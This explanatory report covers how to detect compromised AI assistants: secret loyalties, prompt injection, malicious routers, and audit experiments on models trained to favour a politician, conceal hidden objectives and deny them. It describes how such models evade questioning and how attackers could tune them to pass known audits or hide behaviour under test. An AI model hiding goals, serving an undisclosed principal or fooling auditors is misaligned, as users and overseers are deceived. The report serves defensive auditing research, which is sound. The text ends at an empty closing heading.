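# Telling a compromised AI assistant from a working one by its outputs

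## What it means to judge an assistant by its outputs

A compromised AI assistant does its user's work but also serves someone the user does not know about. For example, a homeowner might ask an assistant to compare quotes for a new boiler. The comparison is accurate, clear and useful, so the homeowner sees no reason to complain. But where two quotes are close, the assistant favours Firm A, an installer that has paid somebody for this preference, and a copy of the conversation, including the homeowner's address and budget, goes to a data broker.

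Judging an assistant by its outputs means trying to tell from them whether it has been compromised. Reading the code, the usual way to find out what software does, helps little because a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. Most people who rely on an assistant never see its weights. They see only its answers and a few by-products of those answers. How much these can reveal depends first on where the compromise is.

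### Where the compromise can sit

The fault may lie in the weights themselves. A developer, or an intruder with access to the training data, can make a model favour Firm A. Every customer then gets a model with that preference, though it may appear only under an activation condition, the circumstance in which a hidden behaviour appears. Researchers call such a preference a secret loyalty if someone installed it on purpose and has not disclosed it, and they call the party it serves the principal. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* discusses hostile states and AI company executives as possible principals. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician.

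An assistant with clean weights can still be compromised by what it reads. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the assistant directly. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) points out that altering one document in the assistant's knowledge base is enough, once the assistant processes it. An auditor who tests the same model without that document will find nothing wrong.

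The remaining place where an assistant can be compromised is the path between model and user. Many applications reach a model through a reseller or router that offers several providers behind one address. The connections on either side of the router are encrypted, but the router itself decrypts the traffic. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router therefore has the full text of every prompt, reply and tool input, and the user's software cannot tell the provider's real response from a substitute. It is unclear how often routers abuse this access. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) screened 3,332 responses from 20 such services and found no confirmed cases of injected content. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found malicious routers altering tool calls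 or taking secrets. The two results are compatible, because Wu and colleagues sent harmless standalone requests, which may not trigger an attack that activates only when credentials or working tools are present.

Inspecting outputs can reveal only one of the two problems in the boiler example. A router that keeps the homeowner's conversation and sells it can still return correct answers, so Wu and colleagues noted that their comparisons could not establish whether messages were stored. The lean towards Firm A, however, has to show up in the answers at some point.

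### What counts as an output

"Outputs" can be defined narrowly or broadly, and the narrowest definition covers only the reply on the homeowner's screen. A single recommendation of Firm A doesn't establish whether the assistant is compromised, because an honest assistant might have made it too.

An auditor with an account and some time can go further by sending many prompts of their own choosing. They might submit the same pair of quotes two hundred times, with the firms' names swapped in half of them, and count how often the assistant favors each firm.

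Token probabilities carry more information per request than the text of a reply. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before choosing each one it computes a probability for every candidate. An auditor who sees those probabilities can read a shift from 50% to 60% off a few responses instead of inferring it from hundreds. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned token probabilities on request. The newest models may be less likely to provide them, though the evidence comes from users' forum posts and not from company statements. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that they are unavailable for reasoning models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest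 Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from its successors.

The steps an assistant takes before answering can also be evidence. Assistants that act on a user's behalf issue tool calls, structured requests to search, send an email or run a command. A tool call that emails the boiler conversation to a broker would be direct evidence, with no statistics needed. Many models also reason in writing before they reply, but outsiders rarely see that text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that the company's interface never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model, and that recent models omit even the summary by default. OpenAI also tells developers that reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface.

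The last kind of output is the timing and size of each piece of a reply. Both the user's device and anyone watching the network can record these, which makes them a side channel, a leak of information through the by-products of a system's work.

An observer who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. White-box access means being able to read or change a model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Many authors add a grey-box category between the two, though they disagree about what belongs in it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the logs, system prompts and tool records of a business that deploys somebody else's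 model. Such a business is the typical operator of an assistant.

| | User | Outside auditor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | Own conversations | Own tests | All traffic |
| Many replies to chosen prompts | Possible, seldom done | Yes, within limits of time and budget | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Rarely | Some models | Some models; all, if it runs the model itself |
| Written reasoning | Summary at most | Usually a summary; sometimes the full text by agreement | As the provider allows |
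| Tool calls | Whatever the application shows | Own tests | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Timing | Own conversations | Own tests | All traffic |
| Weights and activations | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, otherwise seldom | Only if it runs the model itself |

Leading developers largely decide what outside auditors get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. Two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

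Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the extra access helps. They trained small detectors to spot lies that four open-weight language models had been instructed to tell. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is chance level. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the activations, the detectors averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations nearest the output, they reached 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and those activations, 0.98. More outputs can make up for much of the missing access, at least for types of lie included in the training data. On other types, the scores of detectors with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

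In another of their experiments, detectors had to notice when a developer had answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The models under test were small classifiers, and detectors that saw only their yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had.

### Misses, false alarms and rare behaviour

Whatever an observer can see, they judge the assistant with a statistical test, which can pass a compromised assistant (a miss) or flag a clean one (a false alarm). Both problems get worse when compromise is rare.

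Suppose the hidden behaviour appears in a fraction *q* of conversations. The chance that one random conversation shows nothing is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* of them in a row show nothing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To see the behaviour at least once with 95% probability, an auditor needs that second figure to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

For *q* = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 29,956 conversations. For small *q* it comes to about 3/*q*, so a thousand clean conversations rule out, at the same confidence, only behaviours more frequent than about 3 in 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In ordinary use, a service with a million conversations a day would show a 1-in-10,000 behaviour about a hundred times daily.

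The formula assumes that the auditor draws at random from real use and recognises the behaviour on sight. Outside auditors seldom have real users' conversations, and if no test prompt meets the activation condition, three million samples will reveal no more than thirty would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the chance of a bad output separately for each query, and finds that much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries where that chance is highest. An auditor who suspects that questions about boilers trigger the behaviour should therefore ask about them, since a good guess about the topic reduces the number of samples needed.

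False alarms are a matter of base rates. Imagine 100,000 assistants of which 1 in 1,000, so 100 in all, are compromised, and a test that catches every one of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and a flagged assistant has about a 9% chance of being compromised. In general, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (*t* × *π*) / (*t* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*)),

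where precision is the share of alarms that are correct, *t* the share of compromised assistants the test catches, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the share of assistants that are compromised. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,000. A second test with the same 1% rate would bring precision up to 91%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running the same test again does not meet that condition.

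Real detectors have error rates well above 1%. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked language models to judge single replies, half of which contained a covert agenda such as undisclosed product promotion. The models were not told what kind of agenda to look for. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of the clean replies but missed 52% of the manipulated ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and flagged 66% of the clean ones. If 1 reply in 1,000 were manipulated, fewer than 2 in 100 of o3's alarms would be correct. Some of the false alarms were arguably fair, since a reply could contain a second manipulation that the answer key did not list. But the manipulations were deliberately overt, which should have made the task easier. These models date from 2025. The later GPT-5.4 was not a clear improvement on GPT-4.1, since it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulations.

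A behaviour's rarity and a judge's false alarms together make the behaviour hard to detect by counting flags. In 30,000 conversations, an auditor can expect three real instances of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate will also flag about 300 conversations by mistake. Chance alone moves that total by about 17 from one batch to the next, so three extra flags don't stand out, and somebody has to read the transcripts to find the real instances.

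### A changed model and a compromised one

When a test correctly flags an assistant, it may show that the model has changed, that it behaves badly, or that it serves a particular party. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others, so even a correct result can be misread.

Researchers commonly express change as KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let a trusted copy of the boiler assistant, given two equal quotes, name Firm A half the time and Firm B the other half, while the model actually serving customers names Firm A 60% of the time. For each outcome, take the trusted copy's probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then add up:

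0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020 nats.

With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity is 0.029 bits. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping the two models in the formula generally changes it slightly. It can be read as the average evidence that one answer gives about which model produced it. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats, so an auditor would need about 150 answers to reach them.

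KL divergence is an average, so a behaviour that ordinary conversations do not trigger barely raises it. In Lamerton and Roger's models it stayed below 0.006 nats per token on everyday chats, even though the models encouraged extreme acts in their politician's favour in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour.

Tests can also flag harmless changes. The test by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes as small as a single step of further training, and by design it does not distinguish a hidden backdoor from a new system prompt or different graphics processors. White-box tests have the same weakness. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten low-price relays as behaving differently from the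 official model, but caution that cached answers, altered settings or an openly disclosed fallback model could each explain a difference.

The reverse error is to assume that an unchanged assistant is safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing a comparison with a trusted copy does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. And if the developer built the preference for Firm A into the model from the start, the trusted copy has it too, so the comparison will not reveal it.

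An assistant can behave badly without benefiting anyone. Srivastav and colleagues cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users and endorsed plainly harmful ideas, which can happen when training rewards agreement. To show that an assistant serves a particular party, an auditor needs matched controls, which repeat the same conversation with only the name changed. When Lamerton and Roger replaced their principal with other politicians, the loyal behaviour appeared in at most 1 conversation in 100. In the boiler example, the auditor would swap the letterheads on the quotes and see whether the recommendation follows Firm A. If it does, the assistant favours Firm A, but the auditor still needs training records or a trail of payments to establish whether anyone arranged this, because a firm that features prominently in the training text might be favoured by accident.

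## Models trained to favour one politician

Nobody knows which of the assistants in public use have a hidden preference, if any do, so researchers can't learn much from them about how often an audit would find one. Instead, they build test models with a known hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, then tried to detect the loyalty only by questioning the models. The worry behind their work goes back to Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. In its scenario, a company's chief executive orders AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on until loyal systems reach the military.

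### What the models do

Lamerton and Roger define a secret loyalty as a shift in probabilities. Write *A* for the principal and *c* for the activation condition. A model is loyal to *A* if

P(output favours *A* | *c*, trained model) > P(output favours *A* | *c*, original model),

while the two models behave alike when *c* is absent. In addition, someone must have installed the shift before release, the model must not reveal it, and it must do harm when active.

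The test models are versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights (1.5B, 7B and 32B). They are trained to favour a real politician, whom the paper does not name. The models encourage users who voice extreme views and want to act on them in the politician's favour, even towards violence or sabotage. They give peaceful supporters who feel helpless advice about joining an advocacy group. They refuse to help extremists who back a different politician.

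The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the activation condition (200 per model) and almost never with other politicians. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician that did not meet the condition. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the conversations. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false positives, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

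On everyday chats, the KL divergence was below 0.006 nats per token for all three models and was 0.0043 for the 7B model. At that rate, someone who had both versions of the 7B model would need about 700 tokens of ordinary text to tell which version had written it at odds of 20 to 1, and would still learn nothing about the politician.

### Asking the models directly

An auditor's chances depend on what they already know, so Lamerton and Roger ran every audit at five levels of knowledge. They also used five static techniques, meaning that the auditor writes the prompts in advance and doesn't adapt them to the replies:

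- In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it serves, when and how.
- In an assistant prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that a confession would be a natural way to continue.
- A scratchpad prefill does the same with what looks like the model's private notes.
- In base-model generation, the auditor removes the chat format, so that the model continues a text instead of answering as an assistant.
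- With model-completed user turns, the auditor writes only the first message. The model then writes both sides of the conversation and in effect questions itself.

Each technique used ten prompts with three answers to each, so every model gave 30 answers per technique at every level. The table shows the highest rate that any static technique reached on any of the three main models, next to the results of Petri, an automated auditor.

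| Level | What the auditor knows | Best static result | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Scores close to untrained models |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Scores close to untrained models |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | Scores close to untrained models |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | Scores close to untrained models |
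| 5 | Everything | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

Knowing the activation condition without the principal did not help. An auditor at level 3 can play a convincing extremist, but the model refuses if that extremist supports the wrong politician. At level 4 the simplest technique, direct interrogation, did best. It worked in 5 of 30 answers on the 7B model and in 3 of 30 on each of the other two. Lamerton and Roger had reported in an earlier write-up, with ten answers per technique, that interrogation never worked, and people still quote that result. A question that works 17% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in six attempts, so ten answers were too few to show that interrogation never works.

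Repeating a question takes little effort, and at a rate of 17% per answer, an auditor who put such questions to the 7B model ten times would have about an 84% chance of at least one true admission. That admission would be hard to recognise, because models that face leading questions about secret loyalties often invent one. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an admission only if it named the right politician, activation condition and behaviour. Their AI judge, which had the correct answers, flagged 106 replies across all the audits, but only 71 held up when Lamerton and Roger read them. A real auditor at level 4 doesn't know the activation condition and has no answer key for telling true admissions from invented ones.

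The zeros at levels 1 to 3 are also uncertain, because each comes from only 30 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 11%, and a technique that worked 5% of the time would still produce no hits about one time in five. Pooling all five techniques gives 150 answers per model at each level and lowers the upper limit to about 2%, though three answers to the same prompt are not fully independent tests. These limits apply only to the prompts the researchers used. The same models respond loyally in 70% of matching conversations, so a run of zeros can show that these questions do not often elicit loyalty, but it cannot rule out a loyalty.

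Such figures may not carry over to models that rarely describe their hidden behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor received ten examples of a model's biased answers and then questioned the model for up to 15 turns. Across 163 test models with planted biases in clinical matters, the auditor recovered the bias more often in the models that described their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

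### Letting another model do the questioning

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one language model to hold long conversations with another and can adapt its approach to the replies. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits of each model at each level. They compared four of Petri's scores, including how concerning a transcript was and how far the model had assisted terrorism, and also read the transcripts for loyal behaviour.

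The three main models never showed the behaviour at levels 1 to 3, and at level 4 their scores were still similar to those of untrained models. Petri reliably created the right circumstances for the behaviour only when it was given full knowledge. The 1.5B and 32B models then behaved loyally in 8 of 20 audits each, and the 7B model in 10 of 20.

The untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits. A small model often goes along with an extreme request whoever it would benefit, and if Petri plays a supporter of this politician, that agreement looks like loyalty. Twenty audits are too few to conclude that the untrained model behaves worse, since the confidence intervals (48–85% for the untrained model, 22–61% for the trained one) overlap, but they do show that a loyal-looking answer is poor evidence of loyalty unless the auditor has something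 to compare it with. In their earlier and smaller run, Lamerton and Roger found that the trained 7B and 32B models usually seemed more benign than the originals, so an auditor who investigated the most alarming models first would have started with the originals. The trained models seemed more benign perhaps because they had learned to refuse most extremists.

Even with full information, Petri triggered the behaviour less often than the researchers' own test conversations did. The researchers see this as a weakness of their test models, and expect that an attacker with more resources could build in a loyalty that shows up more reliably.

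### Changing only the name

Matched controls can show whether loyal-looking answers reflect a real loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7B model at level 5 with four alternative politicians. Static prompts about the true principal produced the behaviour in 9 of 50 answers (18%), and prompts about the alternatives produced it in 4 to 8%. The interval for the true principal, 10–31%, overlaps with those for the alternatives, which reach as high as 19%. But the four alternatives together showed the behaviour in only 10 to 14 of 200 answers, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Petri's scores also separated the true principal from the alternatives on three of four scales.

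At level 4 Petri found no meaningful difference between the names, because the model showed almost none of the behaviour without the activation condition. Comparing names might expose a broader loyalty more easily. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an entry to a hackathon in July 2026, describes a 7B test model with an unknown principal. When questioned, the model denied any hidden loyalty, but given business scenarios that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The entry is weak evidence because it covers a single model and reports no rates.

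An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could try every plausible pair. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, that comes to

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 audits.

Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search of this kind computationally prohibitive. At an assumed price of one dollar per audit, it would cost $100,000, which would be prohibitive for most outside auditors but easily affordable for a large developer.

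Clean models can also cause false alarms. If a clean model gave a loyal-looking answer in 5% of audits, about 13 of the 5,000 pairs would show five or more such answers out of 20 by chance. Raising the threshold to seven would remove nearly all of these false alarms and still give the auditor a 94% chance of catching a model that responds to the right pair half the time. No threshold would work for a clean model that gives such answers in 70% of audits, as the small Qwen model did. If the true condition is not among the 50 tested, the auditor may find nothing even after running all 100,000 audits.

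### Screening the training data

A developer can also look for the loyalty in the training data. Lamerton and Roger prepared three datasets in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the conversations taught the loyalty and the rest were ordinary chats. They drew 100 conversations at random from each and asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

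| Share that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The share of alarms that were correct falls from 71% to 33%, but the 33% is one correct alarm out of three, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 79%. These counts are too small to show that screening gets worse as harmful examples become rarer. A random sample of 100 should have contained about twelve, six and then three harmful examples as they became rarer, so the screening model gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the harmful examples.

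That would probably be enough for a developer, because even one conversation in which an assistant gives practical advice on political violence has no innocent reason to be in the training data and should prompt an investigation. Screening also worked on the three diluted sets, where questioning the models did worst. Models trained on those sets behaved loyally in 56 to 65% of matching conversations, yet at level 4 no static technique caught any of them in more than 1 answer in 30. With full knowledge, Petri triggered the behaviour in 3 of 20 audits of one model and never in the other two.

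The examples in this experiment were blatant, but an attacker might choose subtler ones. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which a fondness for the United Kingdom passed from one model to another through text that no longer mentioned the country. Screening the text failed even when the screening model was told exactly how the attack worked. Asking the finished model direct questions had some success, the opposite of what happened with the Qwen models. Kwon adds that naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from planning on its behalf, and that nobody has shown that such innocent-looking data could produce a model that does so.

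Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors probably need to combine black-box audits with both data screening and white-box audits. They did not test any white-box methods, and most outside auditors have neither the training data nor the weights.

### Narrow and broad loyalties

One kind of user triggers the Qwen models' loyalty, and it leads to one kind of action. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and others) sets out a research agenda that sorts loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from a single password to every conversation. Breadth of action is the range of things the model may do, from one fixed output to whatever it selects as most useful to its principal.

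A boiler assistant that adds a sentence praising Firm A whenever someone types a certain code has little breadth of activation or action. Both are much greater in an assistant that looks for a way to help Firm A in every conversation, for example by recommending the firm, playing down a bad review or finding fault with a rival's guarantee. The Qwen models have moderate breadth of activation, because many different wordings of extreme support trigger them, but little breadth of action.

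The agenda calls for test models across this whole range and for trying existing defences on them. It also proposes research on which attacks are feasible, how to protect monitoring systems from tampering, and how to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

Kwon argues that broad loyalties are harder to find. Many tools for detecting backdoors look for a shortcut that links a fixed trigger to a fixed output. A broadly loyal model that adapts its behaviour to each situation may contain no such shortcut, and the auditor has no particular output to look for. The model could also refrain from acting on its loyalty when it detects signs of a test.

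But a model that acts more often leaves more evidence. By the formula for rare behaviour, an auditor needs about 300 random conversations to catch a behaviour that appears in 1 in 100, and about 30,000 for one that appears in 1 in 10,000. Kwon adds that a model that weighs up whether to help its principal has to do so even when it then does nothing, which might be visible in its written reasoning or its activations. He also expects a broad loyalty to take more training data, which would give screening more to find. One commenter objected that a capable model has already learned what most organisations want and how a loyal agent would behave, so a few examples might be enough. Kwon accepted that how much more data a broad loyalty would take is an open question.

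The experiments so far give the reply only modest support. Lamerton and Roger also built a less selective 7B model, which encouraged extremists in 39% of conversations directed against its politician and in up to 19% of those about other politicians. With full knowledge, Petri triggered this model's loyal behaviour in 14 of 20 audits, compared with 10 of 20 for the selective version. Static questioning at level 4 detected the loyalty in 8 of 150 answers, compared with 5 for the selective version, which is no real difference, and it detected nothing at levels 1 to 3. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes a 1.5B model with a wider range of actions, for which detection rose from 10 to 19% at level 4 but stayed at zero at levels 1 to 3. Both models' loyalties are still much closer to narrow than to broad. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a 2026 page from a research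 training programme, includes how broad a test model's loyalty can be among its questions for future projects.

Detection also depends on how strong the bias is in each answer, and a broad loyalty can make it weaker. An auditor needs about 150 answers to detect an assistant that names Firm A in 60% of evenly matched cases. If the assistant names the firm in only 52%, each answer carries about 0.0008 nats of evidence and the auditor needs about 3,750. A patient auditor could collect that many boiler quotes, and Firm A gains little from so small a bias. The reply is therefore convincing for loyalties that benefit the firm through many small favours, but not for a model that behaves perfectly until one decision matters enough, such as how to train its successor. Forethought's report describes this second kind of model.

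### Whether a planted loyalty is easier to defend against

A model can also acquire hidden goals by accident, when training rewards something other than what the developer intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than this accidental misalignment. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or up to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems, whereas there is no such list for accidental goals. One attacker is also unlikely to get into every company, so models from different companies could check each other's work, but accidental misalignment might affect all of them at once. Finally, a developer that traces a loyalty back to the person who installed it can keep that person from trying again.

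*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that tampering leaves traces in logs, data and weights. In a 2025 auditing exercise, three teams discovered a model's hidden objective by finding the training data behind it. A loyal model may also need a way to recognise its principal, in which case a defender could impersonate the principal and see how the model responds.

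The same essay's main reason for doubt is that a planted loyalty, unlike accidental misalignment, has an intelligent adversary behind it. An attacker who knows which audits a developer runs can keep adjusting the model until it passes them, and can train it not to react to the obvious tests for each name on the list. Deterrence is also uneven. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), an insider risks criminal prosecution, while a state risks diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. Cross-checking between companies loses its value if one of them pulls far ahead, which the author who proposes it considers more likely than not. Accidental loyalties could also help hide planted ones, since Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views on some political questions and nobody has admitted to arranging it.

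The Qwen experiment bears most directly on the advantage of a short list of principals. An auditor working through such a list reaches level 4 at the right name, and at that level Petri could not tell the loyal models from clean ones. Cutting the list from 100 names to 25 reduces the sweep from 100,000 audits to 25,000, but the auditor still has to guess the conditions. Kwon concedes a similar point: there are fewer candidates to check than possible triggers, but each check takes much more work. The other advantages, such as access logs, training records and the power to dismiss an attacker, belong almost entirely to the developer, so they are of little use to an outside auditor or to a customer who suspects the developer itself.

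## Automated auditors tested on 56 models with hidden behaviours

Lamerton and Roger tested one kind of hidden behaviour in one family of models. Other researchers have varied the behaviour, the training and the auditor's tools, first in a contest between human teams and then in a benchmark that automated auditors can run any number of times.

### The auditing game of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave in whatever ways it had learned would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that rate a model's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher marks to any recipe containing chocolate, and also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then looked for the objective.

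Three of the teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, in which 1 document in 10,000 discussed the invented flaws. All three found those documents and used them to identify the objective. The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. Another didn't use the weights. It prefilled what looked like the model's private notes, and the model then mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data.

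The fourth team could only send prompts, and it failed. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and had not found a common cause. Marks and colleagues think it could have succeeded in principle, because prompts alone can get the model to mention the Oxford study, and the model lists all 52 flaws when asked about that study by name. But the team had too many possible explanations. For example, it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly. With access to the training data, it could have checked this in many cases.

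The four teams differed in size and experience, so their results can't establish how much each kind of access helps. A human team also can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, but an automated auditor can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and its success rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for interpreting the model's activations and for searching its training data by meaning were key to solving the game.

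### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A method that finds the answer in one game may work only for that answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who seem to work at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Another is secretly loyal to Russia and subtly favours its geopolitical interests in discussions of policy.

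The researchers made the 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of installing them and two ways of then training the model not to confess. Transcript training installs a behaviour using example conversations in which an assistant shows it. Document training uses texts that describe an AI system with the behaviour and call that system by the finished model's name. The milder training against confessing teaches the model to imitate cleaned-up answers, and the contrastive version also teaches it to avoid the original confessions.

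Without this last step, document-trained models confessed in reply to about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones to about 9%. Contrastive training cut those figures to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is an investigator agent, a language model that works through a task by itself with a set of tools. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It chats with the model under test, logs observations, keeps a list of hypotheses, and then makes up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A separate model checks whether any guess is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each success rate below is based on 56 × 16 = 896 runs.

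| Investigator's tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three scaffolded sampling tools | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

Ordinary chat was enough to reveal behaviours that appear all the time, such as flattery and self-promotion. It often failed to trigger the secret loyalty even once, so the investigator could not identify it.

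### What the sampling tools do

The three best tools all make the model produce text that an assistant would not normally write. They closely resemble techniques that Lamerton and Roger used by hand: prefilling the model's reply, letting the model write the user's messages (user sampling) and removing the chat format (text completion).

Each tool also came in a bare version, which the investigator mostly neglected or used badly. It never tried bare text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. With scaffolding, a helper model writes a varied set of inputs instead of the investigator, a program runs the model under test on all of them, and the investigator gets every input back with its output. The investigator can also give the helper a hint about what to try.

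The model that praises Anthropic staff shows why this works. In ordinary chat the investigator rarely found the behaviour, because it had no reason to present itself as an Anthropic employee. But when the model had to write users' messages, it produced users like those in its training data, including people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then tried such introductions and saw the feedback change. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one, both with the milder training against confession. A boiler assistant that favours Firm A only for customers in one city might reveal its bias in the same way, by writing messages from a suspicious number of customers in that city.

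The investigator did slightly worse with Petri's summaries than with chat alone. Most of Petri's default scenarios test for sabotage, which has little to do with these 14 behaviours. In runs where the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

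Researchers call all of these tools black-box because none of them reads the model's weights or activations, but some of them need more access than a user has. A customer of the boiler assistant can only type a message and read the reply. They can't write the assistant's half of the conversation, have the model write the customer's half, or remove the chat format, because the application assembles that text before the model receives it. Many developer interfaces don't allow these things either. Even the ordinary-chat investigator could write its own system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The 58.0% result therefore comes from an auditor with unusually free access to the model, and 35.5% is already a generous estimate for a persistent customer.

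### How the training affects the audit

The averages also hide large differences between models with the same behaviours. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with contrastive training. On the transcript-trained models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 additional tool sets did worse than chat.

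The difference probably comes from the training data. A document-trained model was trained on descriptions of its own behaviour, so it can reproduce one when an auditor gets it to continue a document instead of answering as an assistant. Scaffolded text completion was particularly effective on these models. A transcript-trained model was trained only on examples of the behaviour, so it may have no description to repeat. Contrastive training adds to the difficulty by making the model less likely to produce confessions.

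An auditor of a real assistant doesn't know how a hidden preference got there, or whether anyone trained the assistant to deny it. If the preference came from example conversations and someone carefully trained the assistant to deny it, the relevant success rate is closer to 22% than to 58%.

### Why access to the inside helped less than expected

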